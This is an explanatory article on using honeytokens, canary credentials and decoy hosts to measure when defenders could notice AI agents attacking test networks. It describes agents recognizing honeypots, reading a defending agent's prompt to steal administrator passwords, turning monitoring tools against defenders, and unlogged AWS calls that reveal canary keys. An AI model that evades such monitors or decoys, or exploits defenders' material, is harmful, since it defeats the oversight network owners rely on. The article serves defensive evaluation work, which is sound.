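# Honeytokens and decoys as measuring instruments in tests of AI intrusion

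## Decoys, honeytokens and tests of AI intrusion

A honeytoken is a piece of data, such as a file, a user account or an access key, planted only to reveal whoever uses it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so contact suggests an intruder. Companies have planted honeytokens in their own networks for years. Researchers who test how well AI systems can break into computer networks have recently begun planting them in test networks to find out when a defender could have noticed the attack.

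For example, an evaluator can generate a fake key that looks like a working login for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's rented computing service, and save it in a backup file near the real credentials. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, suggests naming the file credentials.legacy. If the AI system under test finds the file and tries the key, it gains access to nothing of value, but the evaluator receives a timestamped alert. The evaluator can then find that moment in the record of the attack and see what the system had and had not yet done.

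Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper from a company that sells decoys, describes a real test of nearly this kind. Tracebit built an AWS account of about 300 resources, made it look like a company's production systems, and gave AI models the keys to a low-privilege identity inside it. In the run that the paper illustrates, a DeepSeek model listed the account's 21 stored secrets and began to read their values. One secret was a decoy, and reading it raised an alert. (This decoy also held text meant to make the model break off its attack, which it did.)

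The DeepSeek model was working as an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools (here, a command line) that plans and carries out actions over many steps. Tracebit's account was a cyber range, a test network built so that researchers can run an attack, reset everything and run it again. The fake key in the first example is a canary credential, a honeytoken that looks like a working password, key or access token and raises an alert when someone uses it. A decoy can also be a whole machine or service, called a decoy host or honeypot, which has no production purpose and records every connection.

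Any recorded interaction with a decoy counts as contact, which has three grades: an agent can list a decoy (see its name among others), read it, or use it. The grade matters in practice. The DeepSeek model read a secret but never tried it anywhere, so a fake key that reacts only to use would have raised no alert in the same run. The field uses terms more loosely. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, reserves "canaries" for honeypots that serve to discover a breach sooner, while Tracebit applies the word to planted secrets and other cloud resources.

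### Why contact with a decoy is a strong signal

Most intrusion detection uses rules that look for suspicious behaviour, such as a login at an odd hour, a program that scans many machines, or a command that administrators seldom type. These rules can also flag harmless activity, because administrators do sometimes type such commands. Bridges and colleagues note that malicious and harmless activity are often very hard to tell apart in a network's logs. The logs are enormous and varied, a single entry seldom contains enough information to judge it, and piecing entries together takes someone who knows both the attack techniques and the particular network.

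Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a network logs a million events a day and suffers one intrusion a year, which leaves ten events in the logs. A rule that flags nine in ten malicious events and one in a thousand harmless ones would produce nine true alerts over the year and about 365,000 false ones (alerts that legitimate people or software cause). Now suppose the same network holds one decoy file. The intruder opens it once, and a badly configured backup program opens it once a month. The decoy produces one true alert and twelve false ones over the year, few enough for somebody to investigate them all.

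Decoys have an advantage because innocent contact with them is rare, so the advantage shrinks wherever such contact is common. Zeltser ranks fake web links in documentation as the noisiest honeytokens, because employees click on links and automated indexers fetch any address they find. Contact with a decoy is good evidence that an intruder is present, but a lack of contact is poor evidence that there is none, since an intruder may have taken another route.

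A cyber range usually has no employees, so nearly every contact with a decoy comes from the agent under test. This makes contact easy to interpret, but it also means that tests there cannot measure how many false alerts the same decoy would cause in an office. The evaluator hardly needs a decoy to learn what the agent did, because the transcript already records every command. But the decoy approximates the view of a defender in a real company, who would receive the alert but have no transcript.

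### From Stoll's files to Canarytokens

Bridges and colleagues date honeypots to at least the 1980s. The best-known early case began in 1986, when Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time and traced it to an intruder. The intruder never stayed connected long enough for the telephone companies to trace the call, so Stoll and his colleagues filled an account with documents from an invented military research project. The intruder stayed online to copy them, and the trace led to Hanover in West Germany. One of the fake documents offered more material by post, and a man in Pittsburgh wrote to ask for it. Stoll told the story in the article "Stalking the Wily Hacker" (1988) and the book *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989).

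Stoll used his bait both to hold the intruder in place and to expose him. Lance Spitzner, who founded the Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that studied attackers by letting them break into monitored machines, generalized the practice. In *Honeypots: Tracking Hackers* (2002), he defined a honeypot as a resource whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised. A honeypot in this sense need not be a computer, and in a 2003 article, "Honeytokens: The Other Honeypot", Spitzner applied the idea to data. He credited the word "honeytoken" to Augusto Paes de Barros. His example was a hospital database with a bogus medical record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor treats this patient, so anyone who opens the record is browsing where they should not.

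A website normally stores one scrambled password for each user, and a thief who copies the file and unscrambles the password can log in. In "Honeywords" (2013), Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed that the site store *k* passwords per user, one real and the rest invented, and keep the record of which is real on a separate machine. A login with an invented password raises the alarm. If the invented passwords are as plausible as the real one, a thief who unscrambles all *k* picks an invented one with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 95% for *k* = 20. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who can tell decoys from real objects, whether that attacker is a password thief or an AI agent.

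Canarytokens, an open-source family from the security company Thinkst, made honeytokens easy to deploy. Thinkst also runs a free service that generates them. As Zeltser describes it, the user chooses one of dozens of types, such as a Word file, a database dump or an AWS key, gives an email address for alerts, and puts the token where an attacker would look. An evaluator can put tokens in a cyber range the same way, without building a detection system.

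### What a test of AI intrusion measures

Governments and AI developers run these tests to learn whether a model could carry out serious attacks. According to *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, a sales page from SpecterOps, a security company that builds ranges, agencies use the tests to assess whether a model threatens national security. Developers use them to decide whether a model is safe to deploy and to compare its completion rates with those of human testers. Older tests relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model exploits one weakness to retrieve a hidden string. Testers then moved to ranges because a real intrusion chains many such exploits across many machines.

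The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, the range that other researchers cite most often in this context. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the final objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The same paper explains that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones and that an agent earns credit for each one it reaches, so a run that stalls halfway still gets a score.

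In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the chain, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Other tests use completion scores, which measure how far the agent got. Tracebit seeded its AWS account with misconfigurations that open ten attack paths, and graded each run by the worst harm the agent achieved, from meaningful reconnaissance to administrator access plus a lasting foothold. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight networks with 156 internal machines and reported the share of tasks solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex agent software, did best on the tasks that start from a foothold inside the network, solving 31.7% of them.

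### The missing defender

One agent may scan every machine and try every password it finds, while another reaches the same step by opening three files and logging in once. Both get full marks for completion, although a security team would probably have caught the first within minutes. Telling them apart requires a person or tool in the test range to monitor what they do.

AISI reports that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI rightly concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Without that penalty, an agent may also be noisier than it needs to be, so a clumsy run in an undefended range does not prove that the same model would be easy to catch. Tracebit tried to address this by instructing its agents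 to act stealthily where possible.

AISI announced in the same April post that future ranges would simulate defended environments, with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity) and real-time incident response. It has since done part of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separately administered sections, for corporate systems, management and research, and the agent had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator account. Both OpenAI models did this in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest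 cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Zero Energy is hardened but only partly defended. Help Net Security reports that it ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts) and no incident response by humans or AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, about two working shifts, during which staff at a real company might have noticed the intrusion. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, cautioned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive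 Capabilities*. The changes that Mathur lists for the next version concern network isolation and the agent's starting position, and do not include adding a response team.

There is some evidence that progressing in an attack and avoiding detection are separate skills. The security evaluator Irregular scores them separately on short, isolated challenges. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. Isolated challenges are very different from a live network, but a single completion score would not have shown this difference between the skills. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include environments with active defenders. A few cyber ranges have begun to add defences. Liu and colleagues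 put honeypots and host defences into some of their networks, and found that the agents triggered the honeypots and left warning signals.

Using a defending team is expensive, and runs are hard to compare because no two teams react alike. Decoys are a cheaper and more repeatable substitute. The evaluator plants them, lets the attack run to its end, and then computes the lead time, which is the interval between the first decoy alert and the attacker's first critical action, such as gaining administrator rights. Tracebit (2026) reported a median of 8 minutes in a benchmark of 951 runs. Lead time measures only how long defenders would have had to respond. Whether they would have used that time depends on people and procedures that decoys cannot simulate.

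### Two questions about the measurements

Decoy makers designed their products to fool people, and it is unclear whether the same decoys work on AI agents. Tracebit's *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* reports that customers now ask about this, and it calls offensive AI agents an existential threat to the company, so Tracebit has a stake in the answer. An agent can read every file and secret it reaches, where a human intruder would get bored or nervous, and that should bring it into contact with more decoys. But reading so much also lets it notice and avoid small oddities, such as a credential that nobody has used for six months. How agents compare with human intruders therefore has to be tested by experiment.

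Results from a range also may not carry over to an enterprise. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy is small, runs entirely on-premises, and has no real users or legacy clutter. Most companies depend on cloud services and have plenty of both users and clutter. A cluttered network gives an agent more places to go besides the decoy, and employees and their software can set off false alerts that make the real one harder to spot. However, Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

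## How contact with a decoy becomes an alert

A decoy produces an alert only if some system records the contact and passes the record on. For example, if a fake AWS key is saved in a text file, the machine that stores the file could record that an intruder listed or read it, but most machines do not log who opens a file unless an administrator turns this on. Amazon records any attempt to use the key. An evaluator who relies only on Amazon's record will therefore see attempts to use the key but not any earlier contact with the file.

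### One AWS key, from planting to notification

Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) describes the whole process for the AWS keys that its free service generates. To get a key, a person enters an email address and a reminder, such as "finance laptop, backup folder". A small program in Thinkst's AWS account then creates a user with no permissions and returns an access key for that user. Because the key is genuine, AWS treats it like any other. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that a well-prepared intruder may still recognize the key as a decoy without trying it, because researchers have catalogued telltale features of the tokens that Thinkst hosts.

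If the intruder tries the key, for instance by asking AWS for a list of storage folders, AWS refuses the request. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the key, the operation and the client software. It passes this entry to CloudWatch, another AWS logging service, where a filter picks it out and starts a second small program. This program forwards the details to Thinkst's token server, which sends the email.

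The email contains the source IP address, the user agent (the name and version that the client software reports) and the reminder. The IP address shows where the intruder used the key, which may be a rented server on another continent, but only the reminder shows where the intruder found it. Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?* therefore advises customers to put each token in a single location.

An organization can also build the alarm in its own AWS account, and Rapid7 (2016) published instructions. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe SPACECRAB, the tool they used to automate the alarm at the software company Atlassian. It issues keys on request and stores each key's location and owner. If somebody tries a key, SPACECRAB adds those details to the log entry and emails or pages the security team.

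Much of the delay arises inside AWS. Thinkst warned in 2017 that an alert could take up to 20 minutes, and its current documentation, *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, gives 2 to 30 minutes. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about 5 minutes for CloudTrail's part of the delay, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of events in the accounts of his company, Tracebit. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over 5 minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing about the events that explained it.

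In a region with hardly any activity, nearly every event took exactly five minutes to be delivered. Cox inferred that CloudTrail starts a timer at the first event, collects any that follow, and delivers the batch after five minutes. A small test account may behave the same way. However, he measured delivery to Amazon's file storage, and delivery through CloudWatch may be faster or slower.

An attacker that is a program can do a lot in the 5 minutes a defender may wait for the log. Tracebit's median lead time was 8 minutes. If that figure counts from the contact itself, a 5-minute wait leaves the defender 3 minutes. The log entry records the time of the call, so an evaluator can report both when the agent touched the decoy and when a defender could have known about it.

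CloudTrail does not log every kind of call, so an attacker could test a key unnoticed. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) reports that a few unlogged calls once revealed enough about the account behind a key to identify it as a canary. Thinkst knew of no such call in 2022, but it knew of unlogged calls that confirm whether a key is valid. As a backup, Thinkst checks an AWS report that lists when each key was last used and on which service. If the report shows a later use than CloudTrail does, Thinkst sends an alert. AWS generates the report at most once every four hours, and the report does not include the IP address or the operation.

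### Keys that nobody tries

Thinkst argues that attackers have to try an AWS key because it might give them access to everything. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes one intruder who tested a stolen AWS key, which set off the alert that exposed the breach. Staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

Bourke and Grzelak published decoy AWS keys on little-known public websites every half hour for about a week. On a site that hosts code repositories, somebody tried 82% of the keys, always about 30 minutes after publication, which suggests an automated search. On a site where people paste snippets of text, somebody tried only 9%, all at least 12 hours after publication. Yet each paste received about 60 views within minutes, and the researchers thought it almost certain that collectors had recorded the keys by then. If they were right, about nine in ten stolen keys on that site raised no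 alert.

People who harvest keys from public websites are quite different from an AI agent inside a network, so these percentages should not be used as forecasts. An agent with a narrow goal could read a key and ignore it, as the DeepSeek model did with the secret in Tracebit's test. The evaluators detected that read because the decoy was in AWS's store for secrets, where AWS logs each request for a secret's value.

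Whether contact with a decoy triggers an alert depends on the log's settings. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, CloudTrail by default records management events but not data events. A request for a stored secret is a management event, while opening a file in S3, Amazon's file storage, is a data event. Under the default settings, a decoy file in S3 therefore triggers no alert, however many times an agent reads it. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) announced that the free service was expanding from keys to other decoy AWS assets.

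Another approach puts the sensor on the machine that holds the key. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes Snare, a tool whose AWS decoy triggers when a program loads the credential, before the program contacts Amazon. This avoids the CloudTrail delay but probably misses an agent that only prints the file on the screen, since no program then loads the credential.

### Links, hostnames and documents

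A web token is a link with a unique address. The evaluator pastes it into an internal wiki page, and if the intruder follows it, the intruder's browser or script sends a request to the token server. The server identifies the token from the unique part of the address and sends an alert with the time, IP address and user agent. Thinkst's *Getting Started* explains that the last part of the address is flexible, so the evaluator can make the same token look like an image or an administrator's page. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that an alert can show a relay's IP address instead of the intruder's, such as Cloudflare's when a fake login page runs on its servers and triggers the token from there.

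A DNS token requires even less from the intruder. DNS translates hostnames into network addresses, and a program normally looks up a name before it connects. An evaluator can write a unique hostname into a configuration file as the address of an invented database. The lookup alone reaches Thinkst's name server and raises the alert, even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. The alert usually contains the address of a DNS server that forwarded the query, not the address of the intruder's machine. Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken* shows how to encode about 125 bytes of extra data in the hostname, enough for a machine's name or a username.

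Many other tokens are built on web or DNS tokens. *canarytokens the maybe not so obvious* (2015) explains how several of them work. In one database token, a trigger (a small program that the database runs on certain events) checks whether a file exists at a network path. The path contains the token's hostname, so the database server has to look up that hostname.

Word documents can trigger alerts in a similar way. Perficient's *How Microsoft Word “Protected View” Stops Information Leaks* (2018) explains that Word can load images and templates over the network, so a document that references the token server will contact it when someone opens the file. The article also describes Protected View, a restricted mode in which Office reduces this kind of exposure, and which may also prevent the alert.

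Thinkst's *MS Word Token* is designed to send an alert when someone opens the document in Microsoft Office on Windows or macOS. Most AI agents in these tests work from a command line, often on Linux, and would extract the text with a script. The script would not normally load the remote image that triggers the alert, so the agent can read the entire document without raising one. A Word token is therefore a poor instrument for measuring AI agents, unless the agent operates a desktop with Office installed.

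### Decoy accounts and audited files

Most companies that run Windows keep their user accounts in Active Directory, a central database on servers called domain controllers. An administrator can mark an account there as a honeytoken in Microsoft Defender for Identity, a product that monitors the domain controllers. Defender then raises different alerts for different kinds of contact with the account. Microsoft rates an alert as low severity if someone looks the account up through LDAP, the usual protocol for directory queries, and as high severity if someone changes the account's details or group memberships. *Deceptive defense* (Swift, 2023) lists a separate alert for login attempts.

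A lookup is weak evidence because ordinary software also searches the directory. Microsoft used to raise a similar alert for lookups through an older protocol, SAM-R, but retired it and advised customers who still wanted one to write their own rule (Microsoft, 2024). An AI agent that asks for all accounts will also get the decoy, without having chosen it. An attempt to log in as the decoy is much harder to explain innocently.

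Swift suggests several ways to lead an intruder to such an account. One is to leave its name and password in a spreadsheet of administrator passwords on a shared drive. Another is to register the account as belonging to a service, such as a database. Any user of the network can ask a domain controller for a ticket to a service, and attackers collect these tickets to guess the service's password offline. A request for a ticket to the decoy account therefore reveals the intruder before any login. If the planted password is false, Windows also logs each failed login as event 4625, and the security team can set a separate alert for that event.

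File auditing covers much of what happens between listing a decoy file and using its contents. On Windows, an administrator can switch on auditing for the file, and the system then logs the account and program that opened it. Linux's audit system can do the same. For a file on a shared drive, Windows can also log the address of the machine that asked for it. Auditing works whatever the file contains, even if an agent prints the text and never acts on it. It also logs every backup program and virus scanner that opens the file, so on a busy server somebody has to exclude those.

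### Decoy hosts

A decoy host records contact itself. OpenCanary, an open-source program from Thinkst, can imitate services such as a file server, a database and a login page on one machine. If an intruder connects to the fake database and tries a password, OpenCanary logs the time, the intruder's address, the service, and the username and password. It can then send the record by email or to a central log. Even a quick scan can leave a trace if it reaches the machine, but the host records nothing if the agent only sees the host's name in an inventory.

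The table sets out what each type of decoy can register when its logging is switched on.

| Decoy | Listing | Reading | Using | Where the record arises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS key in a file | No | No | Yes | AWS's audit log |
| Secret in a cloud store | Only as part of a general listing | Yes | Only if the secret contains another token | The cloud provider's audit log |
| Web or DNS token | No | No | Yes | The token's web or name server |
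| Word document | No | Only when Office opens it | Only if it contains another token | The token's web or name server |
| Directory account | Yes, with false alerts | Yes, with false alerts | Yes | Domain controllers |
| Audited file | If the folder is audited too | Yes | Only if it contains another token | The machine that stores the file |
| Decoy host | If a scan reaches it | Yes | Yes | The host itself |

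OpenCanary is a low-interaction decoy, which means it imitates the outside of a service and offers little behind it. A high-interaction decoy is usually a real system that the intruder can break into and explore. It reveals much more about the intruder's methods, but it takes more work to run, and an intruder who gains control of it might attack other machines from there. Cowrie is a popular open-source decoy that imitates a machine with remote login. Bridges and colleagues place it between these two types.

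A low-interaction decoy may be enough if its only purpose is to raise an alert, because the first connection does that. A more realistic decoy helps a defender who wants to study the attacker or keep it occupied. It also helps an evaluator who wants to see what the agent would do next, since an agent soon runs out of things to do at a bare login prompt.

### Hosts simulated by language models

Some developers now simulate the machine with a language model. When the intruder sends a command or a web request, the model generates a plausible reply, and there is no real system behind it for the intruder to take over. In principle, this combines the realism of a high-interaction decoy with the safety of a simple one.

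Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, tested the idea with web services. They asked five inexpensive models to impersonate each of 16 small applications, such as a forum, a shopping cart and a login service, from its technical specification. The attackers were four AI agents with a goal such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. The researchers told the agents that they might face a honeypot and could stop if they detected one. The agents also attacked real, vulnerable versions of the same applications and broke in on 59% to 99% of attempts, depending on the agent. They were therefore competent attackers, though their models are older than those that solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

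The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the simulated services and 30.7 to simple decoys that answered by fixed rules. They recognized the simulated services as honeypots in 24% of runs on average, and the rule-based decoys far more often. In a follow-up test, one agent, Google's Gemini CLI, reported a honeypot in 33% of runs against a simulated service and in 26% of runs against real applications, so its reports were weak evidence that a target was a honeypot.

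Slow replies were the most obvious weakness, and the agents repeatedly cited them as evidence of a decoy. The models' median response times ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds. Vero and colleagues tried a faster model, which cut the response time against Gemini CLI from 2.5 to 0.6 seconds, but the rate at which Gemini CLI detected the decoy rose from 38% to 50%. Reusing stored replies cut the time to 0.2 seconds, but the detection rate rose to 79%. Gemini CLI recognized Trapster, an existing open-source decoy framework, in at least 97% of runs, with or without Trapster's language model. The researchers had expected this, because Trapster's model receives only the web address of each request and cannot follow a detailed specification.

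The researchers pointed each agent straight at a decoy, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would come across one. All the simulated services would have raised an alert at the first request, including those the agents recognized.

In *ReconPotBench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set models the harder task of impersonating an entire Linux machine. They wrote 1,032 sequences of three commands, like those an intruder types to explore a machine, and recorded the real output on a physical computer. One sequence retrieves the addresses of a wireless network card, then its configuration, then details of the device. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each reply resembled the real output and whether the three replies in a sequence were consistent.

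The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced replies that resembled the real output only 30% of the time, compared with 17% for Cowrie. But Cowrie gave consistent replies in 45% of sequences, and no model did so in more than 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose replies scored highest for usefulness to an attacker, was consistent in only 11%. It was most consistent on commands about connections and the programs behind them (30%) and almost never consistent on the table that links network addresses to hardware addresses (1%).

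The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, may be a weak point. Two graduate researchers checked 416 sequences from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and agreed with the judge's verdict on consistency in 97% of them. A judge that called every sequence inconsistent would have agreed with them nearly 90% of the time, so the 97% is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues also gave every model the same prompt and no separate record of the machine's state. A program that stored the invented addresses and device names and supplied them for each reply might be much more consistent.

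Honeyval's services look more convincing than ReconPotBench's machines partly because a small web service with a written specification has far less to keep consistent than a whole computer. Vero and colleagues also measured whether an attacker noticed the Honeyval decoys, while Wang and colleagues compared ReconPotBench's replies with real output and used no attacker. An agent may overlook many errors that a comparison would count. But contradictions matter in both studies, and Honeyval's agents often cited replies that conflicted with earlier ones as their reason for suspecting a decoy.

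### Silent, stale and ill-fitting decoys

The most serious failure in a cyber range occurs when a token cannot reach its server. Evaluators often cut a range off from the internet so that the agent cannot attack anyone outside. If the agent finds a fake AWS key and tries it, the request never reaches Amazon, so CloudTrail logs nothing and the evaluator counts no contact, even though the agent used the decoy. Web tokens, Word documents and internet-based DNS tokens fail the same way.

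The sensor therefore has to be inside the range. An evaluator can host the Canarytokens software there, together with a DNS server that directs the tokens' hostnames to it. File auditing, Windows event logs and OpenCanary also work without the internet, as long as the log collector is inside too. For AWS keys, the evaluator needs either a local imitation of AWS that logs requests or a range built in a real AWS account, as Tracebit's was. Even in a partly isolated range, network filters can evidently block the decoys' traffic, since Thinkst's support site has instructions for exempting its decoys from several companies' filters.

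A single trial from the agent's starting position would reveal most of these faults. For the AWS key, Thinkst offers a short script that tries to create a user called TestMePlease. The evaluator runs it and waits for the alert email. Repeating the trial before each series of runs is worthwhile because administrators delete decoy files that nobody seems to need, and some AWS key tokens expire automatically. An agent may also delete a decoy or switch off logging after it gains administrator rights, so the evaluator should store the records on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

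A decoy can also work correctly and still look fake. Bridges and colleagues report that earlier researchers used 20 signatures, based on the default replies of open-source honeypots, to find over 19,000 of them on the internet. Other decoys imitate a small household device but run several databases. Swift recommends reusing a departed employee's directory account as a decoy, because a new account has no history of logins or group changes. He gives the same advice about password spreadsheets, because an old creation date is more convincing. This can backfire in a newly built range, where an account with five years of history stands out if the evaluator created every real account within the past week.

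## Placing decoys in a test network and scoring contact

A decoy that looks genuine and reliably raises its alert can still produce a misleading result if it is badly placed or if there are too many others. Even a careless agent may never find a decoy hidden where no attacker needs to go, while a careful agent will probably touch at least one if the evaluator plants fifty. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026), in *Beyond Guesswork*, call the methods for measuring how well deception works underdeveloped, so evaluators have few settled rules to follow.

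### Tracebit's range and its faults

According to Tracebit, the AWS range in which it tests its decoys can set up 120 copies of a simulated company at once, each with about 300 resources. The most complex scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company, with operational documents, backups, secrets and working code that fit together. Several routes lead from a limited foothold to sensitive data, and an agent can find them by ordinary exploration. Tracebit puts decoys where an attacker would expect such objects and matches their names and contents to the surroundings. Without decoys, an agent takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to compromise the whole environment.

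To test a new technique, Tracebit starts from a blank copy, adds the decoys, and creates one such environment per model, plus a control for each. It keeps the model, provider, prompt and time budget the same in the decoy environment and its control, and runs each model ten times per technique. A run ends when the agent compromises the environment, gives up or runs out of time.

Tracebit reports three problems from building the range. Agents spotted its fake AWS, found footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring code failed to recognize. The fake AWS was probably a local imitation, since Tracebit says it tried the usual local setup or single bare account and got bad data.

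Faults in the test setup can distort the measurement. An agent that recognizes the network as fake may behave differently from one that believes it is real. An agent that starts with a foothold already inside the network may bypass the decoys near the entrance, which lowers the contact rate even if the agent is no more cautious. If the scorer misses a successful attack, the evaluator may credit the decoys with preventing it.

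Using a fresh copy of the network for each run removes old footholds, but agents find other shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an attacking agent shared a management host with a defending agent, read the defender's prompt there, and used the administrator passwords in it. An agent could find a list of decoys the same way, so the list and the scoring code belong on a machine outside the range.

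Somebody has to read transcripts to catch scoring errors. NIST used an automated tool to search for cheating and had people check every instance it reported, but warned that the tool could have missed some. An evaluator of decoys should also read a sample of the runs scored as failures, because any unrecognized successes will be among those runs.

Fresh copies of a test network have their decoys in the same places. Repeated runs on these copies show how much one model's behaviour varies, but not how much the result depends on where the decoys are. Moving the decoys between runs makes the results reflect both sources of variation.

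### On the attacker's path or off it

An on-path decoy sits where the attacker must look to make progress, while an off-path decoy can be skipped. Placement can greatly change how often agents touch a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) found that an agent ignored decoys beside its route, but that agents used a canary credential in 19 of 20 sessions when it replaced the leaked key they needed.

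On-path decoys are useful for measuring how early a defender could be warned. But if every route crosses a decoy, every competent agent will touch it, and the contact rate will not distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Off-path decoys are better for measuring how widely an agent explores, because it has to leave its route to reach them. A test can include both if the evaluator scores them separately.

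A decoy's position on the attacker's path also affects how much it hinders the attack. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, added decoys to a simulated network of nine machines and services. They cloned the real ones, so each decoy looked as attractive as its original. Simple learning programs then attacked the network, with decoys placed either from the attacker's starting point onwards or from the final target backwards. Decoys placed early in the path hindered the attackers more and wasted more of their actions. These programs learned by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with general knowledge of networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

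An attacker that already knows the network can avoid decoys until after it has stolen the data. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) ran scripted attackers against a 50-host replica of the network involved in the 2017 Equifax breach. Honeypots and fake credentials that led to them delayed an attacker modelled on the original intruders by 49%, but delayed an attacker that already knew the layout by only 2.5%. In the run the paper illustrates, the informed attacker touched decoys only after it had copied all the data. A contact rate would count that run as a detection, although the alert came too late to protect the data.

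In a second network, modelled on a pipeline operator's, Singer and colleagues gave the informed attacker a false map and concentrated the decoys around the industrial controls. This slowed the attacker by a factor of 3.2 but left less critical machines open.

### Why credentials make good bait

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two professional training networks, mostly by using stolen or guessable credentials. The first network imitated a technology company. In 4 hours and 11 minutes, the agent took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered, without exploiting any software vulnerabilities. It found the login for a firewall in a configuration file, moved to a second firewall, and entered the monitoring systems with their default passwords. In the second network, which joined a healthcare provider to a government agency, the agent cracked a shared administrator password that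 gave it access to six more hosts.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues group the compromised hosts in both networks by method of entry. Unchanged default accounts gave access to eight hosts, passwords extracted from the Windows domain to seven, a reused password to six, and credentials found in files or logs to three. Password guessing and a software exploit gave access to one host each.

This is a good reason to plant credentials, but a fake password in a text file imitates only the category with three hosts. To catch an agent that tries factory passwords, the evaluator needs a decoy service with a login page. A decoy host also helps detect password reuse, because an agent that tries one password on every machine will try it there too. Not every attack began with a credential. On MHBench, an open-source set of test networks, the same model broke in through a known flaw in web server software,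 then used stolen login keys to move between machines. A decoy key on the web server would have been in its path, but it might have bypassed a decoy login at the entrance.

The monitoring systems are another promising place for decoys. In a later session on the company network, an AI defender changed all the domain passwords but left the monitoring systems' factory passwords in place. The attacker logged in to those systems, searched the recorded commands, and found the one the defender had used to set a new administrator password. The attacker used monitoring tools to attack the network in three of the four experiments the researchers compared. An evaluator could therefore plant a canary credential in a command log. The same behaviour is another reason to store decoy alerts where the agent can't reach them.

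These results come from one attacking model and very few sessions, one for each pairing of network and defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the agent to work slowly and blend in, but it scanned ports and guessed passwords in bulk, so they think their tests overestimate how easily a defender would detect such an attacker.

### The comparison arm

A test needs a comparison arm without decoys to show that decoys slowed or stopped an attack, because the agent might have failed anyway. An evaluator who only wants a contact rate can omit this arm, since contact in it is zero by definition. When Singer and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a network with no deception, it stole data in only 2 of 10 trials. With decoys, it succeeded in 0 of 10 under each of three strategies. If decoys had no effect, a gap as large as 2 against 0 would occur 47% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard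 test for small counts. Pooling the three strategies into 0 of 30 lowers the figure to 6%, which is suggestive but still weak evidence.

The comparison arm should differ only in the decoys. Planting a fake key where a real one used to leak removes a weakness as well as adding a decoy, so Ghifiardi included an arm that closed the leak and planted nothing. A baseline can also contain decoys already. The one in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) had ordinary canaries, whereas the environment that an agent compromises in 15 to 20 minutes has no deception technology. Comparisons with that baseline measure what nine further techniques added, but can't show the effect of the canaries themselves.

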